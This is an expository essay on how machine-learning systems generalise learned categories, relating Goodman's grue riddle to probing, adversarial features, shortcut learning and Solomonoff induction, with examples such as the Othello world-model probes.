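# Which concepts an AI system treats as natural: ontology identification and the grue problem for learned representations

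## What it means for a learned category to be natural

A machine-learning system learns its categories from a finite set of examples, and the examples always fit more than one category. The people who train it usually intend a particular one ("cat", "tumour", "safe human"), but they can only check its classifications on the cases they have. Its behaviour on other cases depends on which categories are natural for it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, call part of this difficulty ontology identification. This is the problem of finding what a human concept corresponds to in a system's own model of the world. That model may divide things up differently from ours and may change as the system learns.

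*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a simple example. Designers train a neural network to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, until it does extremely well. By accident, the top-left pixel of every training photo is red. They then give the network a photo whose top-left pixel is yellow. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The designers wanted the network to compute x, but it may have learned x ⊕ y, where ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of the two values is 1. In the training photos y is always 0, so x ⊕ y equals x.

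| Photo | "Cat or dog" (x) | "Cat or dog, reversed when the pixel is not red" (x ⊕ y) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | cat | cat |
| Dog, red pixel | dog | dog |
| Cat, yellow pixel | cat | dog |
| Dog, yellow pixel | dog | cat |

No one seriously expects a practical network to fail like this, but that confidence must come from something other than the photos, which support both rules equally. "Cat or dog" is the intended rule here. The other is a grue-like alternative, meaning that it agrees with the intended rule on all the training data and differs from it elsewhere. The name comes from a riddle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946 about emeralds that are "grue", or green until some date and blue afterwards.

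### Why fitting the examples does not settle new cases

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called parameters. A photo enters as a list of pixel values. Each layer combines the numbers in its list according to the parameters, applies a simple nonlinear step, and passes a new list to the next layer. The last list gives the answer. The parameters start out random. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the correct labels. The training algorithm calculates which small change to each parameter would lower that loss, makes the changes, and repeats this many thousands of times.

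Nothing in this procedure refers to cats. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) remark in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". A network that computes x and a network that computes x ⊕ y with the same confidence have the same loss on every training photo, and their losses would still be equal after a million more photos with red pixels. Other rules fit the training photos too, since ten new photos with yellow pixels can be labelled in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and each labelling agrees with some rule that gets all the training photos right.

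*What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026), a paper on learning visual concepts from very few images, gives a useful condition for when examples are sufficient to label a new set of images. They are sufficient as long as all the candidates that fit the examples agree on the new labels, even if more than one candidate remains. "Cat or dog" and its reversed twin agree on every further photo with a red pixel, so the ambiguity does no harm for those photos and matters only for photos that the two label differently.

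The classical guarantees about learning also stop applying at roughly this point. In the 1980s learning theorists proved that a rule which fits enough examples will, with high probability, be right about most new cases, provided that the class of candidate rules isn't too rich and that the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. The photo with the yellow pixel violates the second condition. It is out of distribution, meaning that the training data contained few or no photos like it.

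So something other than the data has to break the tie. Inductive bias is the general name for it: whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit its data equally well. For a learner that reasons with probabilities, the bias takes the form of a prior probability, the probability that it gives to a hypothesis before it has any data. Bayes's rule then shows how little the photos contribute:

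P(x-rule | photos) / P(reversed rule | photos) = P(x-rule) / P(reversed rule)

When two rules both predict the training labels perfectly, the terms for the data cancel, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same after training as before. In an ordinary neural network, nobody writes down these prior probabilities. The network's preference for one rule over another results from its architecture, random starting point and training algorithm, and researchers mostly have to discover it by experiment. Aaronson and colleagues propose that it helps to prefer rules that depend on few features, but the merits of this proposal depend on what counts as a feature.

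### Reading a category off a network

A network's answers on familiar inputs don't show whether it has learned x or x ⊕ y, so we might look inside the network. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, that changes with the input. A representation is the pattern of activations by which a trained model encodes something about its input.

The standard tool for reading a learned category from a network is the probe. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear version in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A researcher freezes the network, runs many inputs through it, and records the activations h at some layer along with the property of interest, such as whether a photo shows an animal outdoors. The researcher then trains a small separate classifier to predict the property from h alone. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where W and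 b are the probe's parameters and g turns the scores Wh + b into a prediction. Probes are no longer only a research tool. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares several designs for use with Google's Gemini models.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, explains that high probe accuracy means the information is present in the activations, while low accuracy means either that it is absent or that the probe is too simple to extract it. Neither result shows whether the network uses the information.

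The best worked case comes from the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small language model trained only on lists of moves to predict legal next moves. The model never received a picture of the board or a statement of the rules. The board position is therefore a latent variable, a quantity that does not appear directly in the data but that a model can use to explain it. Non-linear probes recovered the position with high accuracy, but linear probes did badly.

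Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why linear probes had performed poorly. Earlier probes were trained to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes trained this way peaked at about 75% accuracy, against 62% for a baseline that always guesses the most likely colour for the square at that point in the game. When Nanda and colleagues instead trained a linear probe to classify whether the square belonged to the player about to move, to the opponent or to nobody, it reached 99.6%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) calls this the more natural choice, since the rule for legal moves requires only distinguishing one's own pieces from the opponent's.

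"Black" is "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones, so "black or white" is "mine or yours" reversed on even moves. This is the same relation as in the pixel example, with the move number in place of the pixel. A linear probe that reads "mine or yours" cannot carry out the reversal, so someone who tried only the human players' colour words with a linear probe would have concluded that the model represented the board poorly.

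Probing shows only correlation, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened. They added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the model's activations to flip a chosen piece, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the model averaged 2.7 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it, so its predictions do depend on this representation.

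The category "mine or yours" is part of the model's ontology, the set of categories and variables an agent or model uses to describe the world. An ontology can be wrong in its details even when every visible answer is right. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) discusses networks that receive pairs of handwritten digits and learn only from the sum of each pair. Such a network can map every pair that adds up to 10 to "8 and 2". It then gets the digits, which are the latent variables, wrong in most of those cases, but the training labels can't correct it because the sum is still right.

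### Three senses of "natural"

The word "natural" has at least three meanings in this literature, and a category can be natural in one sense but not in another. The claim that the intended rule is natural and the grue-like alternative is not is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which sense is meant.

A category may be natural because it is *useful for predicting the world*. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical summary by Erik, Leon and Lawrence of a research programme by John Wentworth, uses the example of a mouse running from a cat. The cat's position and direction matter a great deal to what happens next, and the movement of each hair hardly matters, so a small summary that keeps only position and direction loses almost nothing useful for prediction. A category may also be natural because it is *favoured by a given learner's inductive bias*, or because it is *shared with humans*, who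 would extend it to new cases in the same way. Erik and colleagues separate the claim that the world permits good summaries from the claim that many different systems learn the same ones. The second doesn't follow from the first, and neither guarantees that the summaries these systems share match human concepts.

Patterns that people don't use can still help a network classify photos. Ilyas and colleagues altered ordinary labelled photos so slightly that people can hardly detect the change, but enough that an existing classifier gave each photo a different, wrong label. They then relabelled each photo with that wrong label. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled. In one version all the dogs might be labelled "cat", and every feature a person would use leads to the wrong answer. They trained new networks on this collection alone and tested them on normal photos with correct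 labels. The networks scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, a set with ten classes where guessing gives 10%, and 64.4% on a reduced version of the larger ImageNet collection. Networks trained on the original photos scored 95.3% and 96.6%. The faint patterns introduced by the alterations must therefore carry real information about normal photos.

It is less clear how much information these patterns carry, and for which learners. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, built image sets that contained mainly such patterns and gave them to several kinds of learner. On the Tiny-ImageNet collection, a classifier trained with labels kept about 65% of the accuracy it would have reached on the raw images. A diffusion model, which learns without labels by restoring noisy pictures, kept about 14%. The patterns' origin in a supervised classifier does not explain the diffusion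 model's low score, because the human-visible features in the comparison also came from a supervised classifier, and the diffusion model kept 86% with those. The faint patterns apparently help with little besides predicting a label. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether features of this sort are real aspects of the world that only an alien perception can detect, or artifacts of the method, like lens flares in a photograph, which can also be useful for prediction. Such patterns also do not explain every image that fools a classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes cases that exploit them from blind spots of one particular network.

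Training can lead a model to favour a feature that is not the best predictor of the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, tested this with artificial data in which two features each indicated the label. One was right 90% of the time. The other was right less often but was easier to extract from the input, a property they call availability. In the image version, the more reliable feature was the colour of a square and the more available one was the colour of a larger circle. A standard image network relied on the circle more than the statistically optimal classifier would. With abstract data, linear models showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, which suggests that the bias comes from the learner rather than the data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that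 a feature's availability itself rises with its correlation with the label, which makes availability and reliability harder to separate outside such designed data.

Some categories are shared with humans but not favoured by the learner, such as "black or white" in the Othello case already described. Every human player has this category, and anyone who knows whose move it is can convert it into "mine or yours" and back, so it describes the board just as well. The model nevertheless organised its activations around "mine or yours". The mismatch is mild because people can easily understand that category, although somebody had to think of it first.

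Even the concepts "shared with humans" vary a good deal. In the comments under *testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project intro*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one contributor describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who navigate by tracking the position of a third, sometimes imaginary, island against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge. Another comment contrasts "tree", which depends mostly on trees, with "justice", which probably also depends on human instincts and history. A learner could study the physical world for a long time without encountering the concept of justice. But once enough people act on a concept, it helps predict what they do, so a system that models people has some reason to learn it.

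Designers who train a system on examples of "safe" and "unsafe" need the category to be natural in all three senses. It has to track something in the world that the examples reveal, the learner has to settle on it over its rivals, and the version learned has to be the one that people would endorse in cases nobody has labelled yet. A mismatch matters more when the system acts, because, as *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* notes, an agent's goals are specified in terms of its world model. A machine that maximises paperclips will make whatever falls under its category of paperclips. The essay guesses that advanced systems will keep roughly human categories for dogs and tables, since there may be no better way to predict what people call a dog, but will abandon ours in physics and mathematics, where humans also keep replacing their concepts with more useful ones. It offers no experiment to support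 this guess, and it leaves open where a category like "safe human" would fall.

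## The grue riddle and the replies to it

David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that past experience never logically guarantees what will happen next. We expect the next piece of copper to conduct electricity because earlier pieces did, and Hume put this down to habit. Later philosophers tried to justify the habit. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, a chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, Goodman (1955) argued that they were looking for the wrong kind of justification. We justify a deduction by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and we keep those rules because they fit the deductions we are willing to accept. Goodman thought induction could be justified the same way, but philosophers still needed to state the rules that separate the predictions we accept from the ones we reject.

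Some generalisations gain support from their instances and others don't, even when the inferences have the same form. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces will, but finding that one man in a lecture room is a third son doesn't make it more credible that the other men there are. A predicate is projectible if its observed instances support predictions about unobserved ones, and the riddle is to say which predicates are projectible and why.

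### Goodman's argument

Pick some future time t. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Nothing has to change colour in order to be grue. Many retellings use another definition, on which a grue stone is green until t and blue afterwards. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, keeps the two definitions apart, though he thinks the core of the riddle is the same on both. They classify stones quite differently:

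| Stone | Grue on Goodman's definition? | Grue on the "changes colour" definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Always green, examined before t | yes | no |
| Always green, first examined after t | no | no |
| Always blue, first examined after t | yes | no |
| Green until t and then blue, examined before t | yes | yes |

Goodman's definition doesn't require any emerald to change color. "All emeralds are grue" implies only that the emeralds nobody has examined by t are blue, and they may have been blue all along. The objection that stones don't turn blue overnight without a cause therefore applies only to the second definition. Goodman's definition separates the emeralds somebody has examined by t from the rest, much as a network's training data is separated from everything else.

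With his definition in place, the argument goes as follows.

1. A generalisation gains support from each of its observed instances.
2. Every emerald that anyone has examined before t is green.
3. By definition, each of those emeralds is also grue.
4. So the same observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", and they support them equally.
5. For an emerald first examined after t, "green" and "grue" imply different colours.
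6. So the observations give equal support to two incompatible predictions.

Goodman takes it as obvious that only the green prediction has real support, and concludes that premise 1 is false unless restricted to projectible predicates.

The problem also extends beyond emeralds. Let "emerose" apply to emeralds examined before t and to roses examined later. Every emerose so far has been grue, so premise 1 supports the prediction that roses examined after t will be blue. Goodman writes, "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." With a suitable predicate, the same observations will support any prediction.

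Goodman argues that background knowledge does not solve the riddle, because the same problem arises for that knowledge. We know, for example, that samples of one material usually conduct alike, and that men in one audience usually differ in how many older brothers they have. Tests on iron make us readier to generalise about zirconium because we accept that things of the same material are uniform in conductivity. But the tests are also instances of a stranger principle, that things are uniform in conductivity if they are all of the same material or all on the same desk. We still have to explain why only the ordinary principle is projectible.

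### Whether it matters that "grue" mentions a time

Most people first object that "grue" is a trick word because its definition refers to a date. In 1947, Rudolf Carnap proposed that induction should use only "purely qualitative" predicates, ones that don't refer to particular times, places or things. Simply banning such references doesn't work, because even "all grass is green" is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green". So the proposal has to be that we can tell from a simple predicate's meaning whether it is qualitative.

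Goodman replies with a second invented word. A thing is bleen if it is blue and someone examines it before t, or if it is green and nobody does. Now suppose that a community grows up with "grue" and "bleen" as its basic colour words and has to learn ours from a dictionary:

- *green*: grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen
- *blue*: bleen if examined before t, otherwise grue

For these speakers, "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date. The definitions are symmetric, so a rule against time-bound predicates would exclude "green" in their language just as it excludes "grue" in ours.

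This reply defeats any test based only on how one word is defined in terms of others. But the two vocabularies might still differ in their history or in how they relate to the speakers' senses or the chemistry of emeralds, and philosophers who reply to Goodman look for differences like these.

### Two emeralds

Probability theory makes it easier to see where the preference for green comes from. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, takes the smallest possible case: we will observe two emeralds, each green or blue. There are four possible sequences, and a prior gives each one a probability. After a green first stone, the probability of a green second stone is

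P(second green | first green) = P(green, green) / [P(green, green) + P(green, blue)]

so the prior has already fixed the answer. For two stones, "grue" means green if observed first and blue if observed second, which makes the sequence green–blue a pair of grue stones. Neth compares three priors, each of which spreads probability evenly over something:

| Sequence | Even over sequences | Even over the number of green stones | Even over the number of grue stones |
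|---|---|---|---|
| green, green | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| green, blue | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| blue, green | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| blue, blue | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| **Second green, given first green** | **1/2** | **2/3** | **1/3** |

All three priors give the first stone an even chance of being green. If it is green, someone who counts green stones comes to expect another green one, while someone who counts grue stones comes to expect a blue one by the same reasoning. Nobody learns anything with the prior that is even over sequences, though it may look neutral. Even after the first 99 of 100 stones turn out green, the last is still as likely to be blue as green.

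Each green emerald that the two counters examine before t widens their disagreement about emeralds examined after t. By the same arithmetic, after n green emeralds, the person who counts green stones gives the next one, examined after t, a probability of (n+1)/(n+2) of being green. The person who counts grue stones gives it 1/(n+2). After 98 emeralds, those probabilities are 99% and 1%, even though both people started with the same opinion about the first stone.

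A natural principle for ruling out the grue prior is exchangeability, which requires sequences with the same number of green stones to get the same probability whatever their order. The grue prior meets this requirement for two stones, since green–blue and blue–green both get 1/3, but not for three. If only the first stone comes before t, the grue prior gives 1/4 to green–blue–blue and 1/12 to blue–blue–green. However, as Neth points out, a grue speaker can instead require exchangeability for grue and bleen, which excludes our prior.

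Neth offers a reason to prefer green to grue that doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary. If we draw emeralds at random, and their colours are independent of when we look at them, our beliefs should be exchangeable, meaning that the order of the colours doesn't affect the probability we assign to a sequence. This is an assumption about the world, and a reasonable one for emeralds, though Neth concedes that a subjectivist about probability can reject it. But some patterns do depend on time, and a learner that is completely immune to grue can't learn them. If its beliefs are exchangeable, it will never come to expect green and blue to keep alternating, however long it has seen them alternate.

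A related reply uses the fact that, on Goodman's definition, examining a stone helps to make it grue. Suppose a jeweller examined a green emerald before t. Had she left it in the ground until later, it would presumably have been just as green, and therefore not grue. So we might allow predictions only from properties that the observed things would have had even if nobody had observed them. This requirement rules out other bad predictions. For example, if every deep-sea fish on a trawler's deck is dead, we don't conclude that the fish still in the sea are dead, because landing the fish killed them. The requirement is less decisive against grue, because "it would have been just as green" is a claim about an unexamined stone, and a grue speaker will say that the stone would have been just as grue, and so blue. Goodman himself thought that questions about what would have happened reduce to the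 question of which predicates to project.

### Old words and innate similarity

Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in hardly any, so when the two lead to conflicting predictions, Goodman favors the one that uses "green". This history breaks the symmetry between the two terms because no community of grue speakers has existed. The solution also fits his view that an inference is justified by its conformity to practice, and it requires no claim about the ultimate structure of the world.

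Scorzato argues that entrenchment is a poor criterion for choosing theories even when we can apply it. An old theory with a long list of patches is better entrenched than a simple and accurate new one, yet scientists often choose the new one. Entrenchment is also hard to measure, because we would need to know when two uses count as uses of the same hypothesis, and whether an experiment repeatable at home thousands of times a day outweighs one at CERN that took twenty years to prepare. He grants that past practice has a lasting effect, because it determines which features of things people record.

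In *Natural Kinds*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1969) looks for the difference between green and grue in the learner, and connects the emerald puzzle to an "innate flair" for natural kinds. We find green emeralds similar to each other, while a collection of green and blue ones looks mixed. The article *Natural kind* quotes his example from behavioural psychology, in which an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without some standard of similarity already in place, every stimulus would be equally like every other, and no learner could form a habit. This reply covers infants and animals, which have no words to entrench. In machine learning terms, Quine is saying that any learner must have an inductive bias.

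To explain why our bias should fit the world, Quine says that our sense of similarity is presumably a product of natural selection, and that science later replaces it with standards further removed from immediate sensation (quoted in the blog post *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). But selection could only act on the past, so if t is still in the future, animals that grouped things by grue would have found food and mates exactly as well as our ancestors did. To infer that our grouping will go on working, we have to project its past success, and which successes to project is the original question. Quine therefore explains very well why we prefer green, but much less well why a differently built learner ought to.

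### Kinds in the world

Perhaps the difference lies in nature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, a kind is natural if it corresponds to a grouping that does not depend on humans. The chemical elements are the standard example. On this view, copper supports generalisations because samples of copper really are alike, and the men in a lecture room aren't alike in any comparable way. Philosophers can treat properties the same way, so that "green" marks a real resemblance among stones and "grue" does not. If this is right, the grue speakers' language describes the world badly even though it is consistent.

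This is the only reply so far that would apply to every learner, whatever its senses or history. Its weakness is that we need a way to recognise natural kinds. Quarks are a strange category, and Scorzato doubts that we could explain why they are more natural than many grue-like concepts without mentioning that our best theories use them. If that is our reason for calling them natural, we can't use naturalness to decide which theories to believe. He adds that natural kinds wouldn't be enough anyway, since one can build an absurd theory from natural categories by stating a crude law and adding a long list of exceptions.

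Some people who work on AI alignment take a more modest position, that categories are natural relative to a universe. Imagine a planet where several green suns are always in the sky and a single blue sun rises and sets. Diamonds there look green while the blue sun is down and blue while it is up. The inhabitants have a short, useful word for this, which behaves like the colour-changing version of "grue". They can recognise such stones by testing their hardness, without checking the time. On Earth, we can learn a stone's colour under a lamp without a clock, but we almost never learn that a stone is grue without learning both its colour and the time. That makes "green" the better category here, by a standard that depends on facts rather than definitions. But those facts can change. If someone put every object in a box with a detector on the outside that reported only "grue" or "bleen", those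 would become the easier categories to learn.

### Convex concepts and direct measurement

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a geometric test for natural properties, which Scorzato recounts and builds on. Gärdenfors proposed that natural properties form convex regions in a space of qualities, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. On a chart with hue on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis, green things fill a vertical strip, which is convex. Grue things fill the green strip below time t and the blue strip above it. This region isn't convex, because a line from a green point just below t to a blue point far above t passes through green hues after t, where things are not grue.

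The test picks out "green" without mentioning definitions, and it gives "natural" a meaning we can check. But a grue speaker would draw the chart with a horizontal axis that runs from grue to bleen, and on that chart grue things fill the unbroken strip and green things fill the broken one. The test therefore works only if we have a reason to choose hue as the axis, and Scorzato tries to derive one from the practice of measurement.

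A direct measurement gives one value with a margin of error, such as 20 ± 1 °C, and never "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Suppose that a laboratory measures an emerald's colour very close to t, using a slightly uncertain clock. On a chart of hue and time, the result is one small box. In terms of grue and bleen, the box splits in two, because the laboratory can't tell whether it made the observation before or after t. So a colour meter and a clock can measure grue, but only indirectly. Scorzato argues that an instrument that detected grue directly would either have a wider margin of error or need new physics with an extra measurable quantity. The wider margin would make the grue theory less accurate than ours, and the new physics would make it more complicated.

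Scorzato prefers theories that are accurate and have short assumptions. Any theory becomes very short if we combine all its laws into one symbol, Ξ, and write "Ξ = 0". To guard against such grue-like tricks, he counts only restatements that keep the same quantities measurable with the same precision, and Ξ generally fails this condition.

One of his examples is the joke conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist. Its defenders have to assume that people lie less than 1% of the time, except for those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld, who lie constantly. They could define "Ξ-people" as everyone except the supposed Bielefelders and say that Ξ-people rarely lie. But then they would have to restate the rest of science in terms of Ξ-people, which would be hard because almost no surveys record whether respondents ever lived in Bielefeld.

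Scorzato says that he is describing how scientists choose theories, and he does not try to prove that their choices will succeed. The case studies he cites in support are his own. The split margin of error appears only very close to t. Long after t, his case against grue rests on missing records. Given a drawer of green emeralds and no notes on when each was first examined, nobody can sort the grue ones from the bleen ones. He acknowledges that this difficulty arises for Goodman's definition but not for the colour-changing one.

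### What a non-human learner would need

*Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, divides philosophical problems into those that successful AI must solve and those that it must evade. It tentatively puts Quine's problem in the second group. Designers can evade the problem as long as they write a program's categories themselves, but not once the program learns its own.

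Entrenchment helps only if the learner has our history of past predictions. A language model gets something close to this from human writing, where "green" is far more common than "grue". An image classifier that starts from random parameters has no such history. Even the language model has no record of human usage for situations that nobody has described, and those are the situations where designers worry most about applying a concept like "safe human".

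Quine's reply would require the machine's sense of similarity to match ours. A network has such a sense, but natural selection never tested it. Buckner asks whether the faint patterns that classifiers use are real features, which is partly a question about how far the two senses of similarity can diverge. If the difference between green and grue lies in nature instead, the machine has to be good enough at prediction to find the real kinds, and the concept that its designers care about has to be one of them. Copper is plausibly a real kind, but it is much less clear that "safe human" is one, because that concept depends partly on what people value.

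Researchers can test convexity inside a network, which is an advantage, using activations in place of hue and time, but the result may not favour the human concept. In the Othello model, linear probes read "mine" almost perfectly but did badly with "black". A linear probe assigns each input to the class with the highest score, and the region where one linear score is highest is always convex, so "mine" occupies a nearly clean convex region in the model's activations. By Gärdenfors's standard, applied to the model's own space, "black" looks like the grue-like concept, even though it is the players' ordinary colour word.

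Scorzato's argument would work only if the machine measured the world roughly as we do and the grue-like alternative depended on something uncertain or unrecorded. This is true of emeralds that come without records, but not of the cat-and-dog network, because every photo it receives includes the exact colour of the corner pixel.

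## Simplicity as an answer, and the language it depends on

"All emeralds are grue" looks needlessly complicated, because it treats emeralds examined after t differently from the rest and nothing in the evidence singles out t. So, as Aaronson (2011) remarks in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the obvious answer to Goodman's riddle is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the data equally well. Goodman replied that people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" the complicated word. Computer scientists have a measure of simplicity that might get around this objection. They count the symbols in the shortest program that produces the data, and a theorem limits how much the count can differ between two programming languages.

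### Why a learner needs some preference

A learner can't escape the riddle by having no preferences. The no-free-lunch theorems show this, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that requires only counting. Suppose an unknown rule gives each of the inputs 0 to 18 one of 19 possible values, and we have seen that it takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Sixteen inputs remain, so 19¹⁶ rules (about 288 quintillion) fit what we have seen, and exactly 19¹⁵ of them give each possible value for input 0. A learner that treats all these rules alike therefore gives each value a probability of 1/19, as if it had seen nothing. The rule most people would guess, that the output equals the input, gives 0 for input 0, while x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), counted modulo 19, fits just as well and gives 9. Experience with earlier problems doesn't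 help either, because the same count applies to a series of problems. Whatever rules turned up before, each possible rule for the next problem appears in equally many of the series that remain.

### Description length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x is the length of the shortest program that makes a computer print it:

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here |p| is the length of the program p in bits, and U is a universal computer, one that can imitate any other computer given a suitable interpreter. A very short program can print a million 1s in a row, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself can print the results of a million coin flips.

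In 1964 Ray Solomonoff used the same idea to define a prior. Imagine that we feed U an endless series of coin flips as its program. The Solomonoff prior of x is the probability that the output begins with x:

M_U(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum runs over every program p that makes U print something beginning with x, as long as no shorter initial part of p does the same. Each extra bit halves a program's contribution, so short programs dominate. After seeing x, the learner assigns probability M_U(x1)/M_U(x) to the next symbol being a 1.

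*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains that this prior is attractive because its predictions converge to the correct probabilities (with probability 1) whenever a computable process generates the data. But no computer can calculate these predictions. Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument shows why a computable predictor couldn't always converge in this way. For any such predictor, a computer can generate a sequence in which the next symbol is always one that the predictor considers at most 50% likely, so the predictor never learns the sequence.

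Both definitions depend on U, which amounts to a choice of programming language. The invariance theorem limits the effect of that choice on complexity. For any two universal languages P and Q, there is a constant c such that

|K_P(x) − K_Q(x)| ≤ c for every string x

To prove this, we write an interpreter for Q in the language P. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest program for x in Q gives a program for x in P, so the complexity of x in P exceeds its complexity in Q by at most the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction. The interpreter doesn't depend on x, so the same bound holds for every string, and a disagreement of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a string of a billion bits.

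### What a constant does to green and grue

Suppose that, in our language, the shortest program for "grue" is 10 bits longer than the one for "green", while in a grue speaker's language it is 10 bits shorter. These differences are tiny by the standards of the invariance theorem, but each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior weight. If we consider only these two hypotheses, we favour green by 1,024 to 1, and the grue speaker favours grue by the same odds. Both hypotheses predict every observation before t perfectly, so the odds stay the same until then. After a million green emeralds, we are still 99.9% confident that the first emerald examined after t will be green, and the grue speaker is equally confident that it will be blue.

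The constant does limit the total loss that a bad language can cause. Let the loss on a prediction be −log₂ of the probability that the learner gave to what happened. Sterkenburg gives a standard bound, which is that a learner that mixes many hypotheses loses at most −log₂ w more than any one of them with prior weight w. The grue speaker gave green a weight of 1/1,025, so if emeralds stay green, her ignorance adds about 10 bits to her loss over all time. Nearly all of that loss comes from the first emerald after t. It is small for a scientist who can learn from a mistake, but the bound doesn't help someone who needs the first prediction after t to be right.

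Sterkenburg also points out that what "up to a constant" guarantees depends on whether we fix the languages or the string first. If we fix two languages and then look at longer and longer strings, the two complexities per symbol converge, but if we fix the string and then choose the languages, the difference can be as large as we like. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves similarly that for any finite set of hypotheses that fit the observations so far, we can construct a universal language that gives the shortest description to whichever one we want. A universal language is a computable way of matching program strings to outputs, and it stays universal if we rearrange which strings stand for these hypotheses and leave the rest alone. Muhlstein adds that no language is simplest overall, because each one needs an interpreter for the others but not for itself. This is Goodman's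 argument about the two dictionaries, applied to programming languages.

According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), averaging over all universal machines gives the same class of priors that we started with, so it doesn't avoid the choice. Someone still has to decide how much weight each machine gets.

Another remedy is to give the learner more data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) grants that for a short string we can always find a machine that predicts any finite continuation we like. It suggests putting prior knowledge, perhaps even all of science, before the data so that the string is never short. This helps somewhat, because the record would include the chemistry of emeralds, and a language with strange colour words but ordinary chemistry would need extra symbols to describe a change at t in how colour relates to chemistry. But the whole record comes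 from before t, so a language whose chemical terms change meaning along with its colour words fits it just as well as ours.

Aaronson thinks computer scientists have good reason to care less about such constants. Their concern is how quickly descriptions of hypotheses must lengthen as n grows, where n is the number of bits needed to specify a single case. A language with "grue" and "bleen" as its basic words might make descriptions ten times as long. If its speakers can define "green" once and reuse the definition, they add only a fixed number of symbols. Either way, the choice of words doesn't turn polynomial growth into exponential growth, which would require a real gap in what the language can express. He therefore calls grue a "small-n effect", which matters less as learning problems become more complicated. He concedes that vocabulary could still matter for predicting the colour of emeralds.

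I think this concession gives away the cases that matter in alignment too.

A photo takes millions of bits to specify, so n is large for the cat-and-dog network, and any program that recognises cats is long. The programs for x and x ⊕ y still differ by only a few symbols. That is a tiny fraction of either program, but the ratio of their prior weights depends on the absolute difference in length.

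### Universal induction from a vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues defend Solomonoff's approach while accepting that simplicity depends on the language. They note that we can read any prior as a preference for short descriptions, since we can always design a code that gives the likeliest strings the shortest codewords. They propose favouring accessible hypotheses instead. Information is accessible if a short instruction can retrieve it from where we are. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can fetch it with one line of code.

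They call the learner's starting position its information vantage point. It consists of a universal computer and a store q of everything the learner already has, such as a snapshot of the web. The prior M^q favours short programs that can look things up in q. Their main theorem compares it with any rival predictor p on any data x:

loss of M^q on x − loss of p on x ≤ I_q(p : x) + constant

I_q(p : x) measures the information about x that the rival's code contains and q lacks. So a rival that beats M^q by 1,000 bits must have roughly 1,000 bits of information about the answers built into it. There is also a proof that no short program can reliably create such information. M^q may still predict badly, but no method we could realistically have used instead would have done much better.

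This is a good defence of our own practice. If emeralds examined after t turn out to be blue, the grue speakers will have predicted better than we did, but nothing available to us pointed to their rule. However, a grue speaker's store contains grue dictionaries and grue textbooks, so the theorem applies equally to her prediction. The constant also depends on the reference computer, and 10 bits were enough to reverse the prediction about emeralds. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that people could agree on a reference computer that keeps the constants small, and that anyone who prefers another language can store an interpreter for it in q. That would settle the matter among people who already share most of their knowledge, but a trained AI system has whatever vantage point its engineers and training gave it.

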